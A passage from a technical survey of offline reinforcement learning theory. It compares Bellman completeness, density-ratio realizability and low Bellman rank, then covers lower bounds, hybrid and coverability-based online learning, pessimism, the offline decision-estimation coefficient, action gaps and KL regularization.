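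Hospital records are harder to use. They may name the treating doctor, but a doctor's policy can change. If a doctor changed practice halfway through the log, and a candidate's average error was $+0.3$ before the change and $-0.3$ after it, then the errors cancel across pairs of that doctor's records, just as they do across pairs from the pooled log. Dividing the records by year would help if the change happened between years, but the date of the change may be unknown.

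Anonymous pairs fit the stored experience of a learning agent better. The agent changes its policy often, so each version may produce only a few episodes. Any two episodes from the same version form a pair, as long as the system saves the version number or at least keeps the episodes between two updates together. Shuffling the transitions and discarding the version numbers is harmless for many algorithms, but it destroys the information needed to form pairs.

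#### Whole episodes

Many logs keep complete episodes, such as a patient's successive visits. Two transitions from the same episode share a policy, but they are usually not independent, so multiplying their errors can give a biased score. Suppose a candidate's errors at two visits are 0.4 and $-0.2$ for half of the patients, and $-0.2$ and 0.4 for the other half. Its average error is 0.1, so the score should be $0.1^2 = 0.01$, but multiplying the errors of the same patient gives $-0.08$, and the wrong candidate passes. The score can also be too high. If the error is $+0.3$ at both visits for half of the patients and $-0.3$ at both visits for the rest, the average error is zero, so the score should be zero, but the product within each episode is 0.09.

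This bias does not affect the true function, because its error at the later visit averages zero regardless of what happened earlier, but the guarantee no longer holds for the other candidates. A valid pair requires one transition from each of two separate episodes generated by the same policy. A log of a million episodes may therefore contain no usable pair if each episode came from a different, unknown policy.

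If all episodes come from one behaviour policy, pairs are easy to find, but they cover only one direction, as in Lemma 21. The order of events within an episode could still help in other ways. In the process of Lemma 22, for example, a learner that saw whole episodes could select those that begin with $p$, 1, 1, even without labels.

Jia and colleagues show that this advantage disappears in the worst case, at least for evaluating a policy under standard coverage. They can convert any problem that is hard with single transitions from one behaviour policy into a problem that is hard with whole episodes. According to Liu and colleagues, the conversion adds steps at which one action redraws the state at random, which breaks the link between earlier and later steps. In their own version, the behaviour policy takes this action half the time, so with 20 added steps the link survives in only about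 one episode in a million. The target policy never takes this action, so evaluating it depends on links that the log almost never contains.

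## Guarantees from other assumptions and from adding new interaction

A learner that relies on low Bellman rank needs policy labels or independent pairs, because positive and negative Bellman errors can cancel in the log. Ordinary single transitions are enough under either of two other assumptions. Under Bellman completeness, the learner can use a second class of functions to estimate squared Bellman errors, which cannot cancel. Under density-ratio realizability, it can use a class of weights, one of which turns averages over the log into averages under the target policy.

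### Bellman completeness

For a candidate $f$ and a second function $g$, let $L(g,f)$ be the mean of $\big(g(s,a)-r-\max_{a'}f(s',a')\big)^2$ over $n$ logged transitions. The learner subtracts the noise as Antos and co-authors proposed, and keeps the candidates with

$$L(f,f)-\min_{g\in G}L(g,f)\ \le\ \epsilon_n,\qquad \epsilon_n=\frac{2H^2\log(N|G|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Completeness means that the class $G$ contains the Bellman update of every candidate, so the left side estimates the squared Bellman error under the log's distribution $\mu$. Liu and colleagues prove in their Lemma 6 that $Q^\star$ probably stays in this set and that the other survivors have small average errors under the optimal policy. The second part follows from

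$$\mathcal{E}(f,\pi^\star)^2\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^\star}}\big[(f-\mathcal{T}f)^2\big]\ \le\ C\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(f-\mathcal{T}f)^2\big],$$

where $C$ is the largest density ratio between $\pi^\star$ and $\mu$, and the last expectation is at most of order $\epsilon_n$.

With a million functions in each class, ten steps, $\delta=0.05$, perfect coverage and 10 million transitions, the average error per step is at most about 0.025, ignoring constants. The corresponding bound for 10 million anonymous pairs was 0.43. Guaranteeing a total error of at most 0.1 over the episode takes about 60 million transitions, compared with 35 trillion pairs.

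The rate is faster than for pairs because the learner can compare two losses on the same records. If $f$ is almost equal to its own update, $f$ and the best $g$ make almost the same predictions, so subtracting their losses cancels most of the noise. The squared error therefore shrinks like $1/n$ and the average error like $n^{-1/2}$. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, obtained this rate for finite classes. Earlier analyses of closely related settings had reached only $n^{-1/4}$.

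A learner that has found a function with small errors still has to choose a policy. If it uses the greedy policy of $f$, its loss is at most

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi_f)\ \le\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^\star}_h}\big[\mathcal{T}f-f\big]+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_f}_h}\big[f-\mathcal{T}f\big].$$

The first sum is large if $f$ is too pessimistic along the optimal policy's path, and the second if $f$ is too optimistic along its own. The log has to cover both paths, but nobody knows in advance which $f$ the learner will pick. Chen and Jiang therefore assume that the density ratio is at most $C$ for every policy. With discounting, the learner then comes within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible value of the optimum after about

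$$n\approx\frac{C\,\log(N|G|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}$$

transitions, up to a constant. Fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly regresses on the previous round's function, has a guarantee of the same order if $F$ also serves as $G$.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, need coverage only of the policy they compare against. For each policy $\pi$ in a set $\Pi$, they keep the functions with a small squared error under the update $\mathcal{T}^\pi$, and then choose a policy by the max-min rule. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

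$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(N|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C_\pi=\max_{f\in F}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2]},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. $C_\pi$ is never larger than the density ratio, and it can be much smaller. In the example with two clinics and errors that are linear in the dose, the density ratio for the medium dose is infinite, but with equal shares $C_\pi$ is at most 1. The single clinic that chose each dose by a coin flip is no longer a problem either, because squared errors can't cancel. For the target that always gives the high dose, $C_\pi$ is at most 2.

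If the log misses part of the target's path, the general version of the bound has an extra term that depends on how much the remaining functions differ on the missing part. Missing data add nothing to the bound where these functions all make the same predictions.

This guarantee requires $F$ to contain a value function for every policy in $\Pi$ and to be closed under every $\mathcal{T}^\pi$. Liu and colleagues prove that if the learner has only candidates for $Q^\star$, completeness and coverage of the optimal policy are not enough in general.

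### Why completeness is hard to arrange

The example with a left and a right state shows how a larger class can lose completeness. The class containing only $f^\star$ is complete, because $f^\star$ is its own update. Adding $f_a$, which predicts 0.9 for the left state instead of 0.8, makes the class incomplete. The update of $f_a$ predicts 0.9 for going left from the start but 0.8 in the left state, and neither function in the class does that. Adding this update as a third function makes the class complete again, because its own update is $f^\star$.

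Someone who knew the process could repair any class that contains $Q^\star$ in this way, with at most $H-1$ new functions per candidate. The learner doesn't know the process, so it has to include the updates under every process it considers possible.

This is manageable if the learner has a list of $m$ complete models of the process, one of which is correct. Chen and Jiang let $F$ contain the optimal value function of each model, and let $G$ contain the update of each of these functions under each model. $G$ then has at most $m^2$ functions, so $\log|G|$ is at most $2\log m$.

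They also consider a learner that sorts states into clusters and uses the class of all functions that are constant on each cluster. They show that this class is complete exactly when all states in a cluster have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each cluster, for every action. Realizability requires only that they have the same optimal values. Two patients whose prospects are equally good for different reasons could share a cluster under realizability but might not under completeness.

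### Density ratios

The learner can do without a class of updates if it has a class $W$ of weight functions that contains the true density ratio $w^\star=d^{\pi^\star}/\mu$. It then keeps the candidates that satisfy

$$\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(s_i,a_i)\Big(f(s_i,a_i)-r_i-\max_{a'}f(s'_i,a')\Big)\right|\le\epsilon_n,\qquad \epsilon_n=BH\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N|W|/\delta)}{n}},$$

for every $w$ in $W$, where $B$ is the largest weight. This is the weighted test that Zanette and Wainwright use, with possible density ratios as the test functions. $Q^\star$ passes every test, up to sampling error. For $w=w^\star$, the mean of the weighted error is the average Bellman error under $\pi^\star$, so that error is at most of order $\epsilon_n$ for every survivor. This is Lemma 7 in Liu and colleagues' paper, and the rate is again $n^{-1/2}$.

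At the coin-flip clinic, the right weights for the high-dose target are 2 on high doses and 0 on low ones. The weighted average shows the error of 0.02, which the unweighted average did not. When the target always gives a medium dose but the log contains none, no weights work. The low-rank method can still evaluate that target if errors are linear in the dose. Finding a suitable $W$ can also be difficult, because the true ratio depends on the unknown transitions.

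The next table compares these assumptions with the two ways of using low Bellman rank.

| Assumption | What the learner needs besides the candidates | Required data | Average error shrinks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman completeness | a class with every candidate's update | single transitions | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Density-ratio realizability | a class with the target's density ratio | single transitions | $n^{-1/2}$ |
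| Low Bellman rank, fixed number of policies | nothing | single transitions with policy labels | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Low Bellman rank, any number of policies | nothing | independent pairs from the same policy | $n^{-1/4}$ |

The first two rows require no low-rank structure in the process. The last two require the target policy's embedding to be a combination of the behaviour policies' embeddings.

### Linear problems that are hard only offline

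Without any of these extra assumptions, realizability can be far from sufficient for offline learning, even when the problem is trivial for an online agent. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) gives an example in which the value function of every policy is linear in $d$ known features. The logged features cover all $d$ directions equally, which is the best possible coverage in this sense. Yet evaluating any policy to within a constant error takes on the order of $(d/2)^H$ transitions.

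With $d=8$, each level of the process has four ordinary states and one special state, and the log contains only the ordinary ones. In an ordinary state, the first action leads to the special state of the next level and the second leads to the corresponding ordinary state. The features make the value of a special state equal to half the sum of the four ordinary states' values under the first action. Those four values are the same, so the special state is worth twice as much as each of them. Each of the four also equals the value of the next level's special state, so the special state's value doubles with each level back from the end.

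With 20 levels, the only informative rewards in the log are at the last level, where ordinary states give a reward of $+1$ or $-1$ with a mean of either 0 or $2^{-20}$. After 20 doublings, the special state at the start has a value of either 0 or 1. Telling these apart requires detecting a bias of about one in a million in a coin flip, which takes about a trillion transitions. An online agent needs only one episode, because the first special state gives an immediate reward of either 0 or 0.5.

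The process has only five states per level, so its V-Bellman rank is at most 5. The logged data lack coverage in the sense of density ratios because they don't include the special states. A linear regression can still predict the values of those states, but its error doubles at every level.

A better log would solve this problem, because 100 states are few enough to sample them all. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether a well-chosen log always helps. In the paper's setting, a helper who knows the family of possible processes, but not which one is real, chooses the data in advance. The log gives the exact rewards and transition probabilities for every chosen state and action, as infinite data would.

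In Zanette's construction, a safe action at the start gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. Every other action is a vector $a$ of length at most 1 with no negative entries. It leads to a second state with probability $a\cdot w/\gamma$, capped at 1, where $w$ is a hidden unit vector, and otherwise ends the episode. The same vectors are available in the second state and work the same way. In one version of the process, no vector gives a reward. In the other, a vector gives a reward of $a\cdot w-\gamma$ if it lies in the small cap around $w$ where this number is positive.

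Taking action $a$ is worth 0 in the first version and $a\cdot w$ in the second, so both optimal value functions are linear. Outside the cap, both also satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. For the second function, the best next action is $w$ itself, with a value of 1, and

$$\gamma\cdot\frac{a\cdot w}{\gamma}\cdot 1=a\cdot w.$$

Both functions therefore have zero Bellman error at every logged action outside the cap. The helper doesn't know where the cap is and would have to probe exponentially many places. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $d=21$, the formal bound exceeds 13 trillion exact observations.

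An online agent needs only $d+1$ policies. It can infer $w$ from the transition probabilities of the first few actions, then try an action inside the cap and observe its reward. Its advantage is that it can choose the last action after seeing the earlier results. Zanette notes that this difficulty disappears in finite-horizon problems with exact feedback, where $dH$ well-chosen observations are enough.

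### Realizability with good coverage

Bounded density ratios would rule out the missing states in the first example, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proves that they still aren't enough. Its class has two candidates, one of which is the value function of every policy, and the density ratio is at most 16 for all policies. Even so, the number of transitions needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

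At the start, one action has a known value and the other leads to a random "planted" state, one of a large hidden subset of the intermediate states. From there the process moves to X, which pays 1, or to Y, which pays 0. The remaining intermediate states, the unplanted ones, lead to Z or Y, but no policy ever reaches them. The log contains both kinds in proportion to their numbers, without saying which is which, and never shows the reward in Z. There are two kinds of process:

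| | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability of X from a planted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of Z from an unplanted state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of logged transitions to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of logged transitions to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Ignoring discounting, the unknown action is worth 1/4 in the first kind and 1/2 in the second, while the known action is worth 3/8. The learner has to tell the two kinds apart, but the overall frequencies in the log are the same for both. The reward in Z makes planted and unplanted states equally valuable, so the candidates don't help separate them either. The learner essentially has to see the same states more than once. With $10^{60}$ possible images as states, even $5\times10^{18}$ records are too few.

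An online agent could take the unknown action a few dozen times and count how often it reaches X. An offline learner could do the same with a log that contained only planted states. The problem is hard because the log also contains data on unreachable states, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. In a second theorem, they use a process with many nested layers and data from a mixture of policies. The required number of transitions then grows either polynomially with the number of states or exponentially with the density ratio or the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$.

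The Bellman rank of the first construction is at most 1, because one of the two candidates is correct. But no policy could have produced the log, so it has no policy embedding and the guarantees for low-rank processes don't apply. Completeness fails because the Bellman update of the wrong candidate takes one value on planted states and another on unplanted ones. To be complete, the learner's class would need a function for every possible planted subset, and the logarithm of the number of functions would grow in proportion to the number of states. A class of density ratios has the same problem, because the true ratio is positive only on planted states.

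Xie and Jiang found in 2021 that realizability is enough under a stronger form of coverage. The log must contain each possible next state $s'$ with a probability of at least $P(s'\mid s,a)/C$, for every preceding state $s$ and action $a$. The log in this construction would then have to include Z, whose reward reveals the answer.

### A positive result for linear classes

Linear candidates become much easier to handle if they satisfy completeness. Golowich and Moitra, in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and needs coverage of only one good policy. They also allow completeness to hold approximately. The inherent Bellman error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$ is the largest distance between the update of a linear function and the closest linear function. Compared with any policy $\pi$, the learned policy loses on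 average at most

$$C_{D,\pi}\cdot\mathrm{poly}(d,H)\cdot\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}}+\frac1{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $C_{D,\pi}$ measures how well the logged features cover the mean features of $\pi$. This doesn't contradict the two linear lower bounds, because $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$ is at least a constant in both constructions.

Because of the square root, even small violations can cause a large loss. Reducing $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces this term only from 0.1 to 0.01, before multiplying by the other factors. In online learning, the loss can be proportional to $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}$ itself, but Golowich and Moitra prove that no offline algorithm can avoid the square root in general.

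The difficulty starts when the reward is linear in two features and the log determines the weight of the second feature but not whether the weight of the first is $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose two actions have the features $(1,\,1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}/2)$ and $(-1,\,1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}/2)$. A policy that flips a coin between them gets an average reward of 1, whatever the unknown sign. A learner that maximises the known part of the reward picks the first action, which adds $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}/2$ to that average but loses 1 if the sign is negative. Flipping a coin would be safe here, but Golowich and Moitra add states in which too much randomness substantially lowers the reward. To balance these risks, their algorithm adds random noise of size about $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BE}}}$ to the weights of its linear policies. The comparison policy in the lower bound is not optimal,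 so it remains open whether the square root is necessary when competing with the optimal policy.

### Adding new data to a log

An agent that has a log and can also collect new data needs less from each source. Song and co-authors proposed Hy-Q, a hybrid method, in 2022. In each round, the agent fits a value function by regression on both the logged and new records, runs the greedy policy for that function, and adds the resulting records to the data.

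The bound on the loss of a greedy policy shows why this works. Its first sum depends on the errors under $\pi^\star$, which are small if the log covers that policy. The second depends on the errors under $\pi_f$, which the agent has just run. These errors can be large in some rounds, but low bilinear rank, Du and colleagues' generalisation of Bellman rank, limits how often this happens. The regressions also require Bellman completeness.

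Hy-Q relies on the log where OLIVE relied on optimism, so it avoids OLIVE's intractable search for the most optimistic candidate.

Suppose that all logged episodes in the left-right example went left and that the first regression predicts 0.9 for the right state. The agent goes right, receives an average reward of 0.5, and returns to the left state once the new records have corrected the prediction. But if the right state gave a reward of 1 and the regression predicted 0.5, the agent would keep going left and never collect the data needed to correct the prediction. The guarantee therefore only compares the agent with policies that the log covers. The guarantee also doesn't apply if completeness fails, as in Foster and colleagues' example, even though a few dozen new episodes would be enough to solve that example.

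### Coverability

Offline coverage can also be useful to an agent that has no log at all. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced coverability, which measures how well the best possible data distribution would cover all policies. For each step $h$, let $\mu_h$ be any distribution over states and actions. Then

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_H}\ \max_{\pi,h,s,a}\frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}=\max_h\sum_{s,a}\max_\pi d^\pi_h(s,a).$$

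The two expressions are equal because the best $\mu_h$ weights each pair in proportion to the highest probability with which any policy reaches it.

Coverability can be small even when there are very many possible observations. Chen and Jiang had already shown that if the agent sees images produced by $Z$ hidden states, and each image contains all the information the agent needs about the future, some mixture of policies covers every policy with a ratio of at most $ZK$. For a grid with 100 cells and four actions, this is 400, however many images are possible. In the tree with a secret path, the agent can reach each of the $K^H$ leaves with certainty, so $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is $K^H$. Chen and Jiang use this tree to show that some processes are not learnable even with complete classes and a freely chosen data distribution.

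According to Liu and colleagues, low coverability allows efficient online learning if the class contains $Q^\star$ and satisfies completeness. Amortila and colleagues showed in 2024 that density-ratio realizability can replace completeness.

The main idea is a counting argument. Let $\mu_h$ be the best distribution for step $h$, and call a state-action pair new until the probabilities with which past policies visited it add up to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\mu_h(s,a)$. Each policy adds at most $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\mu_h(s,a)$, so the total while the pair is new is at most $2C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\mu_h(s,a)$. Summed over all pairs, this is $2C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. For the grid, that is at most 800, so over 100,000 rounds the agent visits a new pair at step $h$ in at most 0.8% of episodes on average. Everywhere else it already has some data, and the more it has, the smaller the errors of the remaining candidates.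 The agent never needs to know $\mu_h$. An offline learner doesn't get this benefit, because its log may not come from a good distribution even if one exists.

Coverability depends only on the process, whereas Bellman rank also depends on the candidates, and either can be small when the other is large. In Dann's bandit with $N$ equally likely contexts and two actions, the Q-Bellman rank is at least $N$, but coverability is 2. In a bandit with one context and a million actions, a policy can choose any given action with certainty, so coverability is a million. If the rewards and candidates in that bandit are linear in ten known features, the Q-Bellman rank is at most 10.

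## Choosing a policy from a set of plausible value functions

With a suitable log, any one of Bellman completeness, density ratios or low Bellman rank gives the learner a confidence set in which every candidate has a small average Bellman error under the optimal policy. The learner still has to choose a policy, and Zanette and Wainwright's max-min rule for doing so needs a suitable candidate for every policy it considers. If the candidates approximate only $Q^\star$, the learner may not find a good policy even with a very accurate confidence set.

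### Accurate candidates and a bad decision

Liu and colleagues prove this with a three-step process. At the start, the agent chooses between actions $u$ and $v$. One of them pays 1 with probability $1/2$, the other with probability $1/2+\Delta$. The better-paying action leads to a random state in group B, and the other to a random state in group A. Each group has $m$ states, and nothing about a state shows which group it belongs to. At the second step the agent has no choice and earns nothing. It moves to state $s_A$ if it was in group A and to $s_B$ if it was in group B. There it picks $x$, $y$ or $z$, and the rewards come in two versions:

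| Final state | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_A$, version 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| $s_A$, version 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| $s_B$, version 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| $s_B$, version 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The optimal policy starts with the action that has the higher average reward and then takes $z$ in $s_B$, for an average total reward of $3/2+\Delta$. The behaviour policy chooses $u$ and $v$ equally often and always ends with $z$, so the density ratio of the optimal policy is at most 2.

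The class has four candidates, one for each combination of better first action and version of the final rewards. It contains $Q^\star$ and satisfies Bellman completeness. All four candidates give every state in groups A and B the value 1, because an agent that knows the final rewards can earn 1 in both $s_A$ and $s_B$. They all give a value of $3/2+\Delta$ at the start. The learner therefore knows how much the optimal policy earns, but not which policy it is.

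Since the log never contains $x$ or $y$, the learner cannot tell which version is true, and its safest final action is $z$. This action gives reward 1 in $s_B$ and 0 in $s_A$, so the learner needs to know whether $u$ or $v$ leads to group B, and it loses $1+\Delta$ in reward if it guesses wrong.

The log offers two kinds of evidence. The first rewards differ by $\Delta$ on average, but detecting this takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ records. The learner could also trace where each action leads, but in a log of single transitions it would have to find the same middle state in a record from the first step and in one from the second. That takes on the order of $\sqrt m$ records. If all versions of the process are equally likely, the average loss with $n$ transitions from each step is at least

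$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{6n^2}{m}-4\sqrt n\,\Delta\right).$$

With a trillion states in each group, $\Delta=0.0001$ and 10,000 transitions from each step, this is 0.48, about a third of what the optimal policy earns.

Theorem 1 adds an earlier step that leads to this process only with probability $4\varepsilon$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, a learner then needs on the order of

$$\frac1\varepsilon\,\min\left\{\sqrt{|S|},\ \frac1{\Delta^2}\right\}$$

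transitions, where $|S|$ is the number of states. Whole episodes would show directly where $u$ and $v$ lead. However, the conversion by Jia and colleagues, which redraws the state between early and late steps, gives a similar bound for whole episodes. The minimum then also includes $2^H$, and the bound loses a factor polynomial in $H$.

Estimation is not the problem here. Under the optimal policy, a candidate that is wrong about the first step has an average Bellman error of size $\Delta$, while one that is wrong about $x$ and $y$ has no error, because that policy takes $z$. A candidate can be wrong in only these two ways, so the Bellman rank is at most 2.

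Normally, an agent that confuses two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$ loses only $\Delta$. But $Q^\star$ measures the return when the agent acts optimally afterwards. The values of $u$ and $v$ differ by $\Delta$ for an agent that knows the best final action, and by $1+\Delta$ for one that has to use $z$. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the class to contain a value function for every policy they consider. The function for the policy that always ends with $z$ would be 0 in group A and 1 in group B, so it would distinguish the groups.

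### Two forms of pessimism

Pessimism can apply to policies or to value functions. The max-min rule applies it to policies. Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of all processes whose optimal Q-function is in the confidence set, and let $J_M(\pi)$ be the value of $\pi$ in process $M$. The rule selects

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M\in\mathcal M}J_M(\pi).$$

Methods for $Q^\star$ often apply pessimism to value functions. They choose the candidate that predicts the lowest value at the start and use its greedy policy:

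$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\ \max_a f(s_1,a),\qquad \hat\pi=\pi_{\hat f}.$$

This is convenient because a candidate for $Q^\star$ directly gives the value of its own greedy policy, but in general not the values of other policies. It can also lead to a bad choice, as Liu and colleagues show with one state, two actions and two surviving candidates. For $\Delta=0.01$, the numbers are:

| | Action $x$ | Action $y$ | Value of the best action |
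|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate $f_x$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Candidate $f_y$ | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Worst case for the action | 0.49 | 0 | |

Pessimism about value functions selects $f_y$, because its highest value, 0.51, is less than the highest value of $f_x$, which is 1. It therefore takes action $y$, which loses 1 if $f_x$ is the true function. Pessimism about policies takes $x$, which loses only 0.02 if $f_y$ is true.

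Even the max-min rule can give too much weight to processes in which every policy earns little. Suppose one plausible process pays 0.01 for $x$ and 0 for $y$, while another pays 0.2 for $x$ and 1 for $y$. Under the max-min rule, the learner takes $x$ to guarantee at least 0.01, but in the second process it then earns 0.8 less than it would with $y$. A learner that minimises its largest loss relative to the best action in each process would almost always take $y$.

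### The offline decision-estimation coefficient

Liu and colleagues also compare losses, and they adjust for how well the log covers the best policy of each process. Their measure adapts the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster and co-authors introduced for online learning in 2021. Let $D^\pi(f,M)$ be the square of the average Bellman errors of $f$, added up over the steps, when the agent follows $\pi$ in process $M$. With $\pi_M$ for the optimal policy of $M$ and $\beta$ for a positive weight, the offline robust decision-estimation coefficient, or Ordec, is

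$$\mathrm{Ordec}_\beta=\min_{\rho}\ \max_{M\in\mathcal M}\left\{J_M(\pi_M)-\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\rho}[J_M(\pi)]-\beta\max_{f}D^{\pi_M}(f,M)\right\}.$$

The learner chooses a probability distribution $\rho$ over policies, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the process in which this distribution loses the most. The last term, in which $f$ ranges over the confidence set, makes some processes less attractive to the opponent. If the set still contains a candidate with a large error under $\pi_M$, the optimal policy of $M$, then either $M$ is not the true process or the log covers $\pi_M$ poorly, because otherwise the tests would have removed that candidate. In both cases, the learner can give less weight to its loss in $M$.

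The online coefficient measures these errors under the learner's own policy. An offline learner cannot run its policy, so Ordec uses the optimal policy of each process instead.

Theorem 2 turns the coefficient into a guarantee. Let $\mathrm{Est}$ be the largest value of $D^{\pi^\star}(f,M^\star)$ in the confidence set, where $M^\star$ is the true process. If the set contains $Q^\star$ and the learner draws its policy $\hat\pi$ from the minimising distribution, then

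$$J(\pi^\star)-\mathbb E[J(\hat\pi)]\ \le\ \mathrm{Ordec}_\beta+\beta\,\mathrm{Est}.$$

To prove this, we subtract $\beta\,\mathrm{Est}$ from the loss and add it back. The loss minus $\beta\,\mathrm{Est}$ is the expression in braces for $M=M^\star$. The true process is in $\mathcal M$, so this difference is at most the opponent's maximum, which equals $\mathrm{Ordec}_\beta$ for the distribution the learner chose.

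$\mathrm{Est}$ measures how well the learner has estimated $Q^\star$ along the optimal path. $\mathrm{Ordec}_\beta$, which Liu and colleagues call the decision complexity, measures how hard it is to choose actions under the remaining uncertainty. In the example with $s_A$ and $s_B$, $\mathrm{Est}$ is at most $\Delta^2$, but the decision complexity is large.

### A gap between the best and second-best action

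The simplest condition that limits the decision complexity is a value gap, meaning that in every state the best action is worth at least $\Delta$ more than any other. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (Chen and Jiang, 2022) uses this condition together with a class of density ratios.

Ties between actions can lead a greedy policy to choose a bad action. Suppose going left at the start eventually yields a reward of 1, going right yields nothing, and every logged episode goes left. A false candidate that agrees with $Q^\star$ on the left but predicts 1 on the right passes every test. Both candidates predict a value of 1 at the start, but the false candidate's greedy policy may break the tie by going right and receive no reward.

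A known gap prevents this, because the learner can discard all candidates with a smaller gap before it starts. Any remaining candidate that prefers going right must value it at least $\Delta$ above going left. If it values left correctly, it predicts more than $Q^\star$ at the start, so a pessimistic learner does not choose it. If it values left too low, the logged data reveal the error. With density ratios of at most $C$ and a class $W$ of weight functions, Chen and Jiang prove that on the order of

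$$\frac{C^2H^7\log(N|W|H/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\Delta^2}$$

transitions are enough. Without a gap, their method can still estimate the value of the optimal policy, from about $C^2H^5\log(N|W|H/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ transitions, even though it may not find the policy.

Liu and colleagues bound Ordec directly in terms of the gap of $Q^\star$. Ordec is a minimum over all distributions, so it is no larger than the value for a learner that plays $\pi^\star$. For a process $M$, let $k$ be the average number of steps at which $\pi_M$ picks a different action from $\pi^\star$ when the agent follows $\pi_M$ in $M$. Playing $\pi^\star$ in $M$ then loses at most $Hk$.

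But $Q^\star$ values each of those different actions at least $\Delta$ below its own choice. By the telescoping identity, applied once in $M$ and once in the true process, this total disagreement of at least $\Delta k$ must show up as Bellman errors. Either $Q^\star$ has a large error under $\pi_M$ in $M$, which the penalty in Ordec counts, or the optimal Q-function of $M$ has a large error under $\pi^\star$ in the true process, which $\mathrm{Est}$ limits. Hence

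$$\mathrm{Ordec}_\beta\ \le\ \max_k\left\{Hk-\frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2k^2\right\}+\beta\,\mathrm{Est}\ =\ \frac{H^2}{2\beta\Delta^2}+\beta\,\mathrm{Est}.$$

With the best $\beta$, Theorem 2 then bounds the loss by $2H\sqrt{\mathrm{Est}}/\Delta$. The bound for pessimism about value functions has the same form but depends on the gap of the chosen function $\hat f$. That gap may be much smaller than the gap of $Q^\star$ unless the learner discards candidates in advance.

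### When there is no gap

A gap in every state is a strong requirement. Suppose one drug is better at low blood pressure and another at high blood pressure. If their values change continuously, they must be equal at some pressure in between. *Offline Minimax Soft-Q-learning Under Realizability and Partial Coverage* (Uehara, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the gap with a soft margin, which only requires near-ties to be rare. For each action, the probability that its value is below the best action's by more than 0 but less than $t$ must be at most $(t/t_0)^b$, over the states that the optimal policy reaches.

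The number of transitions then grows like $\varepsilon^{-(4+2b)/b}$. This is $\varepsilon^{-6}$ for $b=1$ and $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for $b=2$, and as $b$ grows it approaches $\varepsilon^{-2}$, the rate for a strict gap. The method also needs a second function class that contains a particular Lagrange multiplier, which plays a role similar to a density ratio.

Continuous actions cause another difficulty, because some actions are always almost as good as the best one. Liu and colleagues observe that this is harmless if nearly optimal actions are also close to the best action and have similar effects. They assume that $Q^\star$ is linear in known features $\phi(s,a)$, and that an action whose features are at distance $x$ from those of the best action is worth at least $\kappa x^p$ less. For example, if each steering angle corresponds to a point on a circle in feature space, then $p=2$, because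 a linear function on a circle has a single maximum and falls off with the squared distance near it. If every policy's value function also changes smoothly with the features, the loss is at most of order $\mathrm{Est}^{1/(2p)}$, which is $\mathrm{Est}^{1/4}$ for the circle, compared with $\mathrm{Est}^{1/2}$ for a gap.

### Regularization

Regularization removes ties by changing the objective. A common choice subtracts $\alpha\log\big(\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\big)$ from each reward, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy. On average, this is $\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The optimal policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

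$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^\star(s,a)/\alpha},$$

where $Q^\star$ now includes the penalties at later steps. If two actions have values 0.51 and 0.49, the reference policy chooses them equally often and $\alpha=0.1$, their probabilities are 55% and 45%. A small error that reversed the two values would merely swap these percentages, whereas a greedy policy would switch completely from one action to the other.

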